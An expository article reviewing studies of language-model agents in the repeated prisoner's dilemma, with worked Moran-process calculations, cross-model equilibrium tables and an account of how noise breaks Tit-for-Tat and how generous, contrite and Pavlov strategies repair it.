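# Whether cooperation among language-model agents survives noise, a changed population mix and a changed prompt

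## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means for cooperation to be robust

Language models, the programs that produce text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly act on people's behalf. They negotiate, bid and share computing resources, which brings them into contact with other language models. Researchers have mostly studied these interactions using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game from game theory in which two players choose again and again between cooperating and taking advantage of each other. The models often cooperate under clean conditions, but they may not when errors sometimes change a player's move, when many players start out aggressive, or when the task is worded differently. Whether cooperation survives these changes depends on what one means by "cooperate".

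### One round, and many

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Most of the experiments with language models use these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more points either way, so a player who cares only about points will defect. But two players who reason like this get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two suspects in separate cells.

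Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy that does this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability $w$. Someone who always cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat player expects $3/(1-w)$ points in total. Someone who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of $5 + w/(1-w)$, which is worse than cooperating when $w$ exceeds 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of $5/(1-w^2)$, and cooperation beats this only when $w$ exceeds 2/3. Above that level, no strategy does better against Tit-for-Tat than always cooperating.

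Against a Tit-for-Tat player, steady cooperation can score only slightly more than alternating between defection and cooperation. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told their agents that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round. At that probability, steady cooperation scores 10 points on average, alternating scores 9.8 and permanent defection scores 7.3.

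Tit-for-Tat never outscores its opponent. In a 1,000-round match against a constant defector, it loses 999 to 1,004. It does well overall because two Tit-for-Tat players earn 3,000 each, while two defectors earn 1,000 each. Axelrod and Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that this kind of reciprocity can get started among non-cooperators, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if both players always defect, neither has a reason to stop, however long the game.

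The argument is also weaker when both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so strictly rational players would defect there, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real players rarely carry this reasoning back to the first round, and language models differ from one another. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round games against scripted partners. When the partner had played generously, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated.

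### Two ways of having a model play

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use "agent" in its game-theory sense, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy. The word often suggests a model that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own, but the experiments discussed here mostly need much less.

A model can choose every move itself. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) gave each model the payoffs as written rules and a record of both players' moves so far, then asked for a single choice in each of ten rounds. They labelled the options F and J so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not steer the answer. This method shows how a model reacts in the middle of a game, and it lets experimenters add a partner's reputation or messages between players. The newer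 models that de Melo and colleagues tested reacted strongly to their partners, with cooperation averaging 91% with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

A single move doesn't show whether the model intended it, so a cooperation rate measured move by move mixes disposition with error. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models on the internal states of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss to recover what those states encoded about an opponent or a hidden card. Acting optimally on that information would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. The models also favoured particular letters as action labels.

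In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) tested whether their models understood the rules and could read the record of play. De Melo and colleagues also had their models play a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, but Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, apparently because they were matching their partner out of habit. A defection by GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore rather weak evidence of selfishness.

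A model can also write a whole strategy in advance instead of choosing move by move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked for strategies in ordinary language, had a model translate them into Python, and ran the programs against each other for 1,000 rounds a match. Each request specified an Aggressive, Cooperative or Neutral attitude, and they collected 25 strategies per attitude from each model under each style of prompt. They used written strategies mainly because models choosing move by move can miss patterns as simple as an opponent copying them. People can also read a written strategy before anyone uses it, and generating one takes a handful of queries, while a long match played move by move would take thousands. Needing fewer queries let Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run groups of up to 256 players.

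The drawback is that the model does not play the game itself. Its program can respond to the other player's moves, but only in ways the model anticipated when writing it. And because the researchers dictate the attitude, the experiment measures what behavior a model associates with an aggressive or a cooperative player, and how well it can write such a player on request. It gives little evidence of how the model would behave without an assigned attitude.

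If each company's model translates its own strategies into code, an apparent difference in temperament may be a difference in programming skill. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, dealt with this by having one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, code the strategies of four Chinese laboratories' models. The same author's earlier study, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in which each provider's model coded its own strategies, has this flaw. *Not a Monolith* also attributes the flaw to the original 2025 benchmark, but this looks like a mistake, because Willis, Du and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o converted all the strategies.

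*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies a variant in which players can read each other's code before the game. Players can then base cooperation on seeing what the other's program will do, rather than on trust built up over past rounds.

### Three things "cooperation" can name

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative. Another is the payoff, usually points per round. The third, used for populations, is which attitude remains after a Moran process, a simulation in which copies of high-scoring players replace others until everyone is of one type.

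Robustness to noise, to a changed population mix and to a changed prompt are separate properties, as an invented example shows. Twelve players each play a ten-round match against every other player. Four always cooperate, four play Tit-for-Tat and four always defect. Suppose the four unconditional cooperators then copy the defectors.

| Type | Cooperative moves at the start | Points per round at the start | Points per round after the replacement |
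|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 1.91 | none left |
| Tit-for-Tat | 67% | 2.24 | 1.47 |
| Always defects | 0% | 2.60 | 1.15 |

At the start, unconditional cooperators earn the least and defectors earn the most, since each defector takes 50 points from every unconditional cooperator. After the replacement, the share of cooperative moves across the whole group drops from 56% to 12%. Even so, the four Tit-for-Tat players are now ahead, because they earn 30 points from each match among themselves and the defectors have no unconditional cooperators left to exploit. If players keep copying strategies in proportion to score, Tit-for-Tat takes over the whole group about two times in three, and then everyone cooperates.

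Real data contain similar disagreements. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma largely by defecting. In the 2025 study by Willis, Du and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's Aggressive strategies under the plainest prompt earned 2.09 points a round against its Cooperative strategies, which earned 1.55. A Cooperative strategy earned 3.00 against the same opponents, so the Aggressive strategies outscored their opponents but earned fewer points than they would have by cooperating.

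Tirapongprasert and colleagues found an odder case using agents that ran on the small model Gemma-3-12B, with a tenth of all moves flipped at random. Two "neutral" agents, told only to maximise their own payoff, earned 2.33 points a round each, while two "benevolent" agents, told not to exploit anyone, earned 1.90. But against the same partner, a benevolent agent earned at least slightly more than a neutral one (2.34 to 2.33 when the partner was neutral). If agents copy whichever type earns more, the benevolent type therefore spreads and the population as a whole earns less. However, a gap of 0.01 is too small to rely on. When the researchers resampled their games with messages allowed, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples.

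Strategies with the same attitude label can behave very differently. In Zúñiga Bolívar's May 2026 study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Aggressive strategies cooperated in 63% of rounds against Cooperative ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did so in under 3%. A population taken over by Aggressive players is therefore much more hostile if they use GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies than if they use Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### Robust in what, and against what

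Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ask of a robust simulation that its conclusions stay stable across reasonable alternative set-ups. To make that checkable one has to name a quantity and name a change. If $Y$ is the quantity, its sensitivity to the change is

$$S = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{changed}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{original}}] \,\right|,$$

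where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many repetitions, since chance plays a part in each one. A small $S$ means that this quantity is robust to this change. It implies nothing about the other two quantities, or about any other change.

Three changes matter here. The first is noise, which turns a player's chosen move into the opposite one with a fixed probability, 10% in most of these studies. The second is a change in the population mix, which is the number of players of each attitude at the start, for instance four of each or eight Aggressive players out of twelve. The third is a change in the prompt, which is the wording used to ask the model for a move or a strategy.

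A useful baseline for each change is the effect it would have if no player reacted to it. Under 10% noise, two players who intend to cooperate in every round still defect a tenth of the time, and their average payoff falls from 3.00 to 2.89. A much larger drop means that players are retaliating against accidental defections. Starting with eight Aggressive players out of twelve raises the chance of an Aggressive takeover to two in three, even if payoffs make no difference. A new prompt that describes the same game has no such built-in effect, so any shift beyond sampling error comes from the model.

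Which models the evidence covers is the remaining thing to know before reading any result.

| Study | Date | Models | How they play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | May 2023 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | every move |
| Willis and colleagues | January 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | whole strategy |
| Fontana and colleagues | June 2025 | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 | every move |
| Willis and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | whole strategy |
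| Zúñiga Bolívar | May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | whole strategy |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 | whole strategy |
| de Melo and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 | every move |
| Ye and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 | every move |
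| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | November 2026 | Gemma-3-12B | every move |

None of these studies tested the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The newest models they tested are from earlier generations, and several are the small, cheap members of their families. Age probably matters, because the jump from about 60% to 100% in the harmony game came between two generations of the same three companies' models. Some of what researchers recorded as temperament in 2023 or 2024 may therefore have been confusion that later models don't show.

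## How a population's equilibrium is measured, and the result without noise

Willis and colleagues designed their 2025 study to find which attitude remains after a population has copied its successful players many times. Two studies from 2026 reused the method almost unchanged, so most of the population results for language models come from one protocol.

### From written strategies to a population

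A model writes its 25 strategies per attitude under one of three prompt styles. The Default style describes the game in game-theory terms, Refine adds a round in which the model criticises and rewrites its own strategy, and Prose gives a real-world story before introducing the game. Once the strategies were in Python, Willis and colleagues checked every program by hand before running it. When they found a bug, they repaired it if the model's intention was clear. Otherwise, they deleted the strategy and asked for a new one. The 75 finished programs form a fixed strategy library.

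They next checked that the strategies behaved as labelled. In 1,000-round matches without noise, ChatGPT-4o's Aggressive strategies under the Default prompt cooperated in 26% of rounds against Cooperative ones. Two Cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in nearly every round.

The players in the population are attitude-agents. Before each match, an attitude-agent draws a strategy at random from the 25 labelled with its attitude. Redrawing for each match makes the result depend on the strategies a model typically writes when asked for, say, an aggressive one. If each player kept the same strategy throughout, a single unusually effective program could spread through the population and determine the result.

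Twelve attitude-agents then go through a Moran process:

1. Every player plays a match against each of the other eleven, and its score is its total payoff.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to score.
3. It picks one player to remove, with equal probability for all twelve, and the copy takes the empty place.
4. The cycle repeats until all twelve players have the same attitude.

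An attitude that has died out cannot return, so every run must end with one attitude in all twelve places. The papers call this end state an equilibrium, which here means only that one attitude is left. An attitude's equilibrium share is the percentage of runs in which it is the one left.

An attitude can win by luck alone. If every match gave every player the same payoff, each of the twelve starting players would have a one in twelve chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole final population. An attitude that starts with four players would therefore win 33% of runs on average. This chance benchmark always equals the attitude's share of the starting mix, and an equilibrium share means little until it is compared with the benchmark. For example, an Aggressive share of 33% from a balanced start would show that aggression gives players neither an advantage nor a disadvantage.

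### One step by hand

The average payoffs that Willis and colleagues published for ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies are enough to work out one step. With four players of each type, an Aggressive player meets three other Aggressive players, four Cooperative players and four Neutral ones. The figures below are points per round, summed over a player's eleven matches.

| Player | Against Aggressive | Against Cooperative | Against Neutral | Total |
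|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 3 × 1.81 = 5.43 | 4 × 2.09 = 8.36 | 4 × 2.26 = 9.04 | 22.83 |
| Cooperative | 4 × 1.55 = 6.20 | 3 × 3.00 = 9.00 | 4 × 2.99 = 11.96 | 27.16 |
| Neutral | 4 × 1.55 = 6.20 | 4 × 2.99 = 11.96 | 3 × 2.99 = 8.97 | 27.13 |

The Aggressive players beat the other types head to head but come last overall. The other eight players earn about 3 points a round against one another, and no Aggressive player earns that much against any opponent.

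Since each attitude has four players, the chance that the copied player is Aggressive is 22.83/(22.83 + 27.16 + 27.13), or 29.6%, compared with 33.3% if the player were chosen uniformly at random. The chance is 35.2% each for Cooperative and Neutral.

This is a small edge. In a single step, the number of Aggressive players goes up only if the simulation copies an Aggressive player and removes a player of another type, which happens with probability 0.296 × 2/3, or 19.7%. The number goes down with probability 0.704 × 1/3, or 23.5%, and stays at four in the remaining 57% of steps.

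But a run consists of many such steps, and the odds shift as the mix changes. In the example run that Willis and colleagues plotted, it took 29 steps until only one attitude was left. Cooperative and Neutral players earn almost the same, so one can treat them as a single type and ask how the odds depend on the number of Aggressive players.

| Aggressive players out of 12 | Total for an Aggressive player | Total for any other player | Falls in the Aggressive number for every rise |
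|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 27.1 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 18.5 | 0.90 |

As the number of Aggressive players grows, their scores fall a little because they have fewer people to exploit, while the other players' scores fall far more because they run out of partners who cooperate. With eight Aggressive players the two groups score equally, and with more than eight the Aggressive players score higher. To take over, they have to grow from four to eight even though they score lower than the others until they reach eight.

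The standard formula for a process of this kind combines all the steps. Write $\gamma_j$ for the last column of the table, that is, the other players' total divided by the Aggressive total when $j$ players are Aggressive. Starting from $i$ Aggressive players, the chance that they take over all twelve places is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1+\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{11}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j}.$$

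If payoffs made no difference, every $\gamma_j$ would be 1 and $\phi_4$ would equal the chance benchmark of 4/12. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, $\phi_4$ is about 21%. An edge of under four percentage points in a single step therefore lowers the chance of an Aggressive takeover by about twelve points over a run.

Willis and colleagues observed 14 Aggressive takeovers in 100 runs. This is consistent with a true rate of 21%, which would give between 13 and 29 takeovers in about 95% of such samples. The later studies used 500 runs, which allows a tighter check. From the published payoffs, the formula gives 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for Qwen3-Max, both with Default strategies. The simulations gave 2% and 1%. At least without noise, the averages in the payoff tables therefore largely predict the outcome of the Moran process.

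### Thirty balanced populations

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the protocol to four Western models in May, with 500 runs per condition and hypotheses stated before the analysis. In the first version of the paper, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's libraries held only 21 and 7 strategies instead of the 75 the protocol requires. The author regenerated them, reran the simulations and published a correction. The figures below are the corrected ones.

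The August study by Zúñiga Bolívar covered four models from Chinese laboratories, again with 500 runs but with a single converter. The author registered both hypotheses before running any tournament. All prompts were in English. Kimi K2.6 took almost five minutes and cost 14 cents per strategy, so the author used Kimi K2.5 instead, which took 80 seconds and cost less than half a cent. All 1,800 strategies together cost about $40.

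Each cell shows the percentages of runs that ended all-Aggressive, all-Cooperative and all-Neutral, in that order. Every population began with four players of each attitude and played without noise.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 / 53 / 33 | 19 / 48 / 33 | 13 / 38 / 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 49 / 47 | 16 / 51 / 33 | 14 / 42 / 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 23 / 39 / 38 | 5 / 48 / 47 |
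| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 49 / 48 | 21 / 47 / 32 | 24 / 47 / 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 42 / 45 | 27 / 40 / 33 | 19 / 43 / 38 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 / 45 | 4 / 70 / 26 | 12 / 45 / 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 47 / 44 | 16 / 39 / 45 | 13 / 41 / 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 46 / 53 | 12 / 44 / 44 | 14 / 44 / 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 13 / 48 / 38 | 18 / 42 / 40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 23 / 46 / 32 | 21 / 37 / 42 |

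The Aggressive share is below the 33% expected by chance in all thirty cells. The highest is 27%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro under Refine, which with 500 runs is about three standard errors below chance. The two older models had only 100 runs per condition, and their highest share, ChatGPT-4o's 19% under Refine, is also about three standard errors below. The pattern holds for ten models from seven companies and for both ways of converting strategies to code, so random variation in the simulation can't explain it.

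Under the Default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 14% is far above the 2% of each of the other three Western models in the May study, with z-scores between 6.6 and 7.2. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 (9% and 8%) are higher than Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max (2% and 1%), and those four differences remain significant after correction for testing six pairs. The four Chinese models and the four Western models both average 5.0%, so the laboratory's nationality does not predict the result on this measure.

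A low Aggressive share seems to reflect aggressors that are too hostile to score well, rather than a gentle model. Qwen3-Max's Default aggressors never cooperate, so its Cooperative strategies soon retaliate, both sides settle into mutual defection, and the aggressors earn 1.00 point a round. Even when playing each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressors cooperate in 41% of rounds and earn about 2 points a round.

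In five of the ten Default libraries, the Aggressive strategies cooperated with one another in less than 10% of rounds, and their shares are 1% or 2%. In the other five, they cooperated with one another in 12% to 41% of rounds, and their shares range from 4% to 14%. Aggressive strategies do worst where they cooperate least with one another, because they reduce each other's scores to one point a round.

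Willis and colleagues also ran a separate tournament 200 times, in which the attitude-agents of both 2024 models played against eleven human-written strategies, including Tit-for-Tat. The Cooperative and Neutral agents did well and the Aggressive ones did poorly. The authors concluded that the models are better at writing cooperative strategies than aggressive ones, but noted that the aggressive strategies might do better against other opponents.

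Across model generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are nearly identical under the Default prompt, at 4/49/47 and 2/49/49. The Aggressive share fell from 14% for ChatGPT-4o to 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, more than sampling error in the runs would produce. However, a different model did the conversion, and each figure comes from a single library of strategies.

### Cooperative and Neutral strategies play almost alike

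Both of Zúñiga Bolívar's papers summarise these results by counting "cooperative pluralities", the combinations of model and prompt in which Cooperative wins more runs than either other attitude. By that count, the Western models score 10 out of 12 and the Chinese models 6 out of 12. The two models from 2024 score 4 out of 6. From these counts alone, a reader might conclude that Chinese models are less cooperative.

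Cooperative usually competes for first place with Neutral, but the two hardly differ. Willis and colleagues read the strategies and found that both kinds tend to open with cooperation and then follow something close to Tit-for-Tat. Without noise, two such strategies never give each other a reason to retaliate, because neither defects first. Even if one would punish a defection for ten rounds and the other would forgive it at once, they would play identically. ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies of both kinds cooperate with each other in 99% to 100% of rounds and earn 2.99 or 3.00.

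In the worked step, Cooperative had a 35.22% chance of being the copied attitude and Neutral had 35.18%. Once the Aggressive players are gone, the rest of the run is therefore close to a series of coin flips between the two. The published near-ties are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Default counts as a Neutral plurality because of four runs out of 500, Kimi K2.5 under Default is at 49 to 49, and Qwen3-Max under Refine is at 44 to 44.

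If Cooperative and Neutral were interchangeable and Aggressive never came first, Cooperative would be expected to come first in six of the twelve combinations, which matches the Chinese count. The chance of ten or more would be about 2%, so the Western count of ten probably reflects some real differences. Under Refine, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's Cooperative strategies earn 2.85 points a round from each other but only 2.31 from its less friendly Neutral strategies, and Cooperative wins 70% of runs.

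The comparison between the two counts is weaker still. Zúñiga Bolívar's August paper compares 6 out of 12 with 9 out of 12, the uncorrected Western count, and reports a p-value of 0.21. With the corrected count of 10, the p-value is about 0.08, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test also treats the twelve combinations as independent, although each model contributes three of them. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a second model re-convert a tenth of the strategies, the plurality changed in five of the twelve Chinese combinations and the Chinese count rose from 6 to 9, while no Aggressive share under the Default prompt moved by more than about four points.

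Which of the two wins also matters little to the outcome, because a population of Neutral players from most of these libraries cooperates nearly all the time. The two shares added together are a more robust summary. In all thirty combinations, at least 73% of runs ended with no Aggressive players, compared with 67% by chance.

### A tournament in which the models choose every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also let a population evolve, but their models played the game themselves. The starting population had 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. The researchers prompted the models to maximise their total score, without telling them to be aggressive or cooperative. The prompt also included the probability that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending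 on the tournament.

In each of five phases, every player met every other, and then the number of copies of each type changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, rounded to whole players. Cooperation did fairly well in the tournaments with a 10% chance of ending. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 88% of its moves and grew from two players to three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% and stayed at two.

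When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, a match lasted little more than one round on average. The 25% chance of another round was well below the 50% at which steady cooperation with a Tit-for-Tat player starts to beat steady defection. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places in the population. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 96% and was extinct by the third phase. Both models had gained from cooperating in the long matches, but only Gemini stopped when cooperation was no longer worthwhile.

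These tournaments are a useful check on the written-strategy method because cooperation did reasonably well in long games even though nobody had assigned it. They are much coarser as measurements of a population's tendency. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so there is no equilibrium share to compare with chance. Rounding also hides small differences. A type with two players needs a score about 12% above average to gain a third player, and one about 13% below average to lose a player. The population did not change in any of the five phases of the tournament with newer models and a 25% chance of ending, and Payne and Alloui-Cros took this for a stable equilibrium. It may be that no type's score crossed those thresholds.

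### Whether alignment training is the cause

Willis and colleagues noticed that the models wrote cooperative strategies even when asked for neutral ones. They suggested that the models may have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game, or may lean towards cooperation. They hypothesised that any such leaning may come from the fine-tuning that aligns models with human values. Zúñiga Bolívar's May paper suggests such fine-tuning as a reason why two generations of Claude look so similar, and adds that similar training data about game theory would also explain it.

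The protocol isn't enough to settle this question. Since the prompt dictates the Aggressive and Cooperative attitudes, only the Neutral strategies are relevant. Those may look like Tit-for-Tat because decades of writing about the repeated prisoner's dilemma recommend it. A model trained on that literature, with no alignment training, might well produce the same strategies.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that models are similarly competent at strategy because companies train them on much the same mathematics and logic, but differ in how cooperative they are because each company has its own alignment training procedure. This fits the differences between companies, but companies also differ in many other ways. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that the two Google models sometimes differ more from each other than models from different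 companies do, which is a problem for any explanation based on differences between companies.

A better test compares versions of one model from before and after such training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared each family's base model with a version fine-tuned on example answers and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, choosing every move. When the players could see the last forty rounds, both trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games that offered a cooperative action and an alternative.

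The gap was widest in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. The base models cooperated in about 54% of moves, the fine-tuned ones in 13% to 16%, and the fully trained ones in 9% to 12%. This is the opposite of what the alignment hypothesis predicts.

The base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time even when Liu and colleagues cut the benefit of cooperating by more than half. A player choosing at random would look much the same, so this rate doesn't show that base models are inclined to cooperate. Training may have taught the models to respond to the game, which in this case leads to defection. But in one model family that the researchers followed through seven stages of training, a later round of reinforcement learning on instruction-following raised cooperation again.

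Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, measured which action a model favoured after each of its layers. In Llama-3-8B, the earlier layers favoured defection. The late layers then raised the probability of cooperation to as much as 95%, before the final layer lowered it to 39%. A comparison with the base model showed that this late rise exists before instruction tuning, which adjusts it but doesn't create it.

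The swing also depended on the actions' names. Three larger models, Llama-3-70B and two versions of Qwen2.5, cooperated in every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed them Circle and Square, cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Part of what looks like a cooperative disposition may therefore be a response to the word "cooperate", which models learn from ordinary text before they are aligned.

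Both of these studies used small or older open models that chose each move, and a large commercial model writing a whole strategy may behave differently. Testing this would mean asking the base and aligned versions of one model for strategies, without naming an attitude, and running the two libraries through the same Moran process. None of the three strategy-writing studies did this, and for most of the models they tested, only the developer has the base version.

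## Why mistakes break reciprocity, and what repairs it

Two players whose strategies never defect first will keep cooperating as long as every move comes out as intended. When a move misfires, one of them defects by accident, and the rest of the match depends on how each player responds. Many of the strategies that language models write are close to Tit-for-Tat, which handles such mistakes badly.

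### Slips, misreadings and a model's own randomness

Game theorists distinguish two kinds of error. Under execution noise, a player means to cooperate but defects by mistake, or the reverse, and both players see the actual move. Under perception noise, a player makes the intended move but the other player misreads it, so their records of the round differ. The action noise in the population studies of language models is execution noise.

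Language models also add randomness, because they sample each word from a probability distribution. Given the same prompt and history, a model may cooperate nineteen times and defect once. That mixture is the model's strategy, so the defection isn't an error in the same sense, as there was no separate intention that the output failed to carry out. In *The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) make the same point about random strategies in general, treating them as important in themselves and not only as faulty versions of fixed rules.

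The other player can't tell a defection that came from the model's sampling from one caused by noise, and both raise the defection rate. If a model chooses cooperation 95% of the time and noise flips 10% of its moves, it defects in 14% of rounds. Without the noise, it still defects in 5%. When a model writes a whole strategy in advance, the sampling happens during the writing, and the finished program then follows fixed rules unless its code includes a random choice. This gives experimenters much better control over the error rate.

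### One slip between two Tit-for-Tat players

Suppose two Tit-for-Tat players have been cooperating and the first one's move misfires in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | cooperates | defects (slip) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Second player | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Each player copies the other's last move, so after the one defection they take turns defecting for the rest of the match. Each now alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of 3.

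Another slip can end the feud or make it worse. In every round of the feud, one player means to cooperate and the other means to defect. If the player who means to defect slips, both cooperate and the feud ends. If the other player slips instead, both defect until there is another slip. The two slips are equally likely.

With a steady error rate $\varepsilon$, a round can end in four ways: both cooperate, only the first player defects, only the second defects, or both defect. Take any one of these outcomes as the result of the next round. One of the four possible current outcomes leads to it if nobody slips, two lead to it if one particular player slips, and one leads to it if both slip. Those probabilities add up to

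$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^2 = 1.$$

So if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next, and any error rate above zero (and below 100%) eventually brings the match to this state. Each player then averages

$$\frac{3+0+5+1}{4} = 2.25$$

points a round, the same as two players tossing coins. The error rate has dropped out of the answer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that Tit-for-Tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

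The error rate determines how long the decline takes. With error rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that a given player cooperates in round $n$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^n$. This falls to 55% by round 10 with 10% noise, but not until about round 115 with 1% noise. A short match can therefore make cooperation look robust. With 1% noise, two Tit-for-Tat players average 2.94 points per round over ten rounds, but only 2.29 over a thousand.

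### Repairs and what they cost

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. Generous Tit-for-Tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also forgives a fixed share of defections at random. Under the usual payoffs the share is one third, the most a player can forgive before an opponent would earn more by alternating between defection and cooperation than by cooperating every round. The alternating opponent earns 5 points in the round when it defects and, if the share forgiven is $g$, an average of $3g$ in the next. At $g = 1/3$ this averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation.

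Contrite Tit-for-Tat keeps track of who is at fault. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing and remain in good standing. A player who defects by mistake cooperates in the next round and accepts one retaliation, and then both cooperate again.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. Suppose two players using this strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake. That player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

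The repairs differ in how many points a pair loses after a slip. Two Contrite players lose 2 points between them, because they earn 5 points instead of 6 in each of two rounds. Two Generous players lose 3 on average, because their feud lasts a few rounds before one of them forgives. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players lose 5, mostly in the round where both defect. The table below gives points per round in long matches, calculated from these rules.

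| Strategy | Against itself, 1% noise | Against itself, 10% noise | Against a constant defector, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 |
| Contrite Tit-for-Tat | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1.00 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Two players who intended to cooperate in every round would average 2.99 with 1% noise and 2.89 with 10%, so all three repairs recover most of what Tit-for-Tat loses. But unlike Contrite Tit-for-Tat, Generous Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift lose points to a constant defector because they keep offering cooperation that it exploits.

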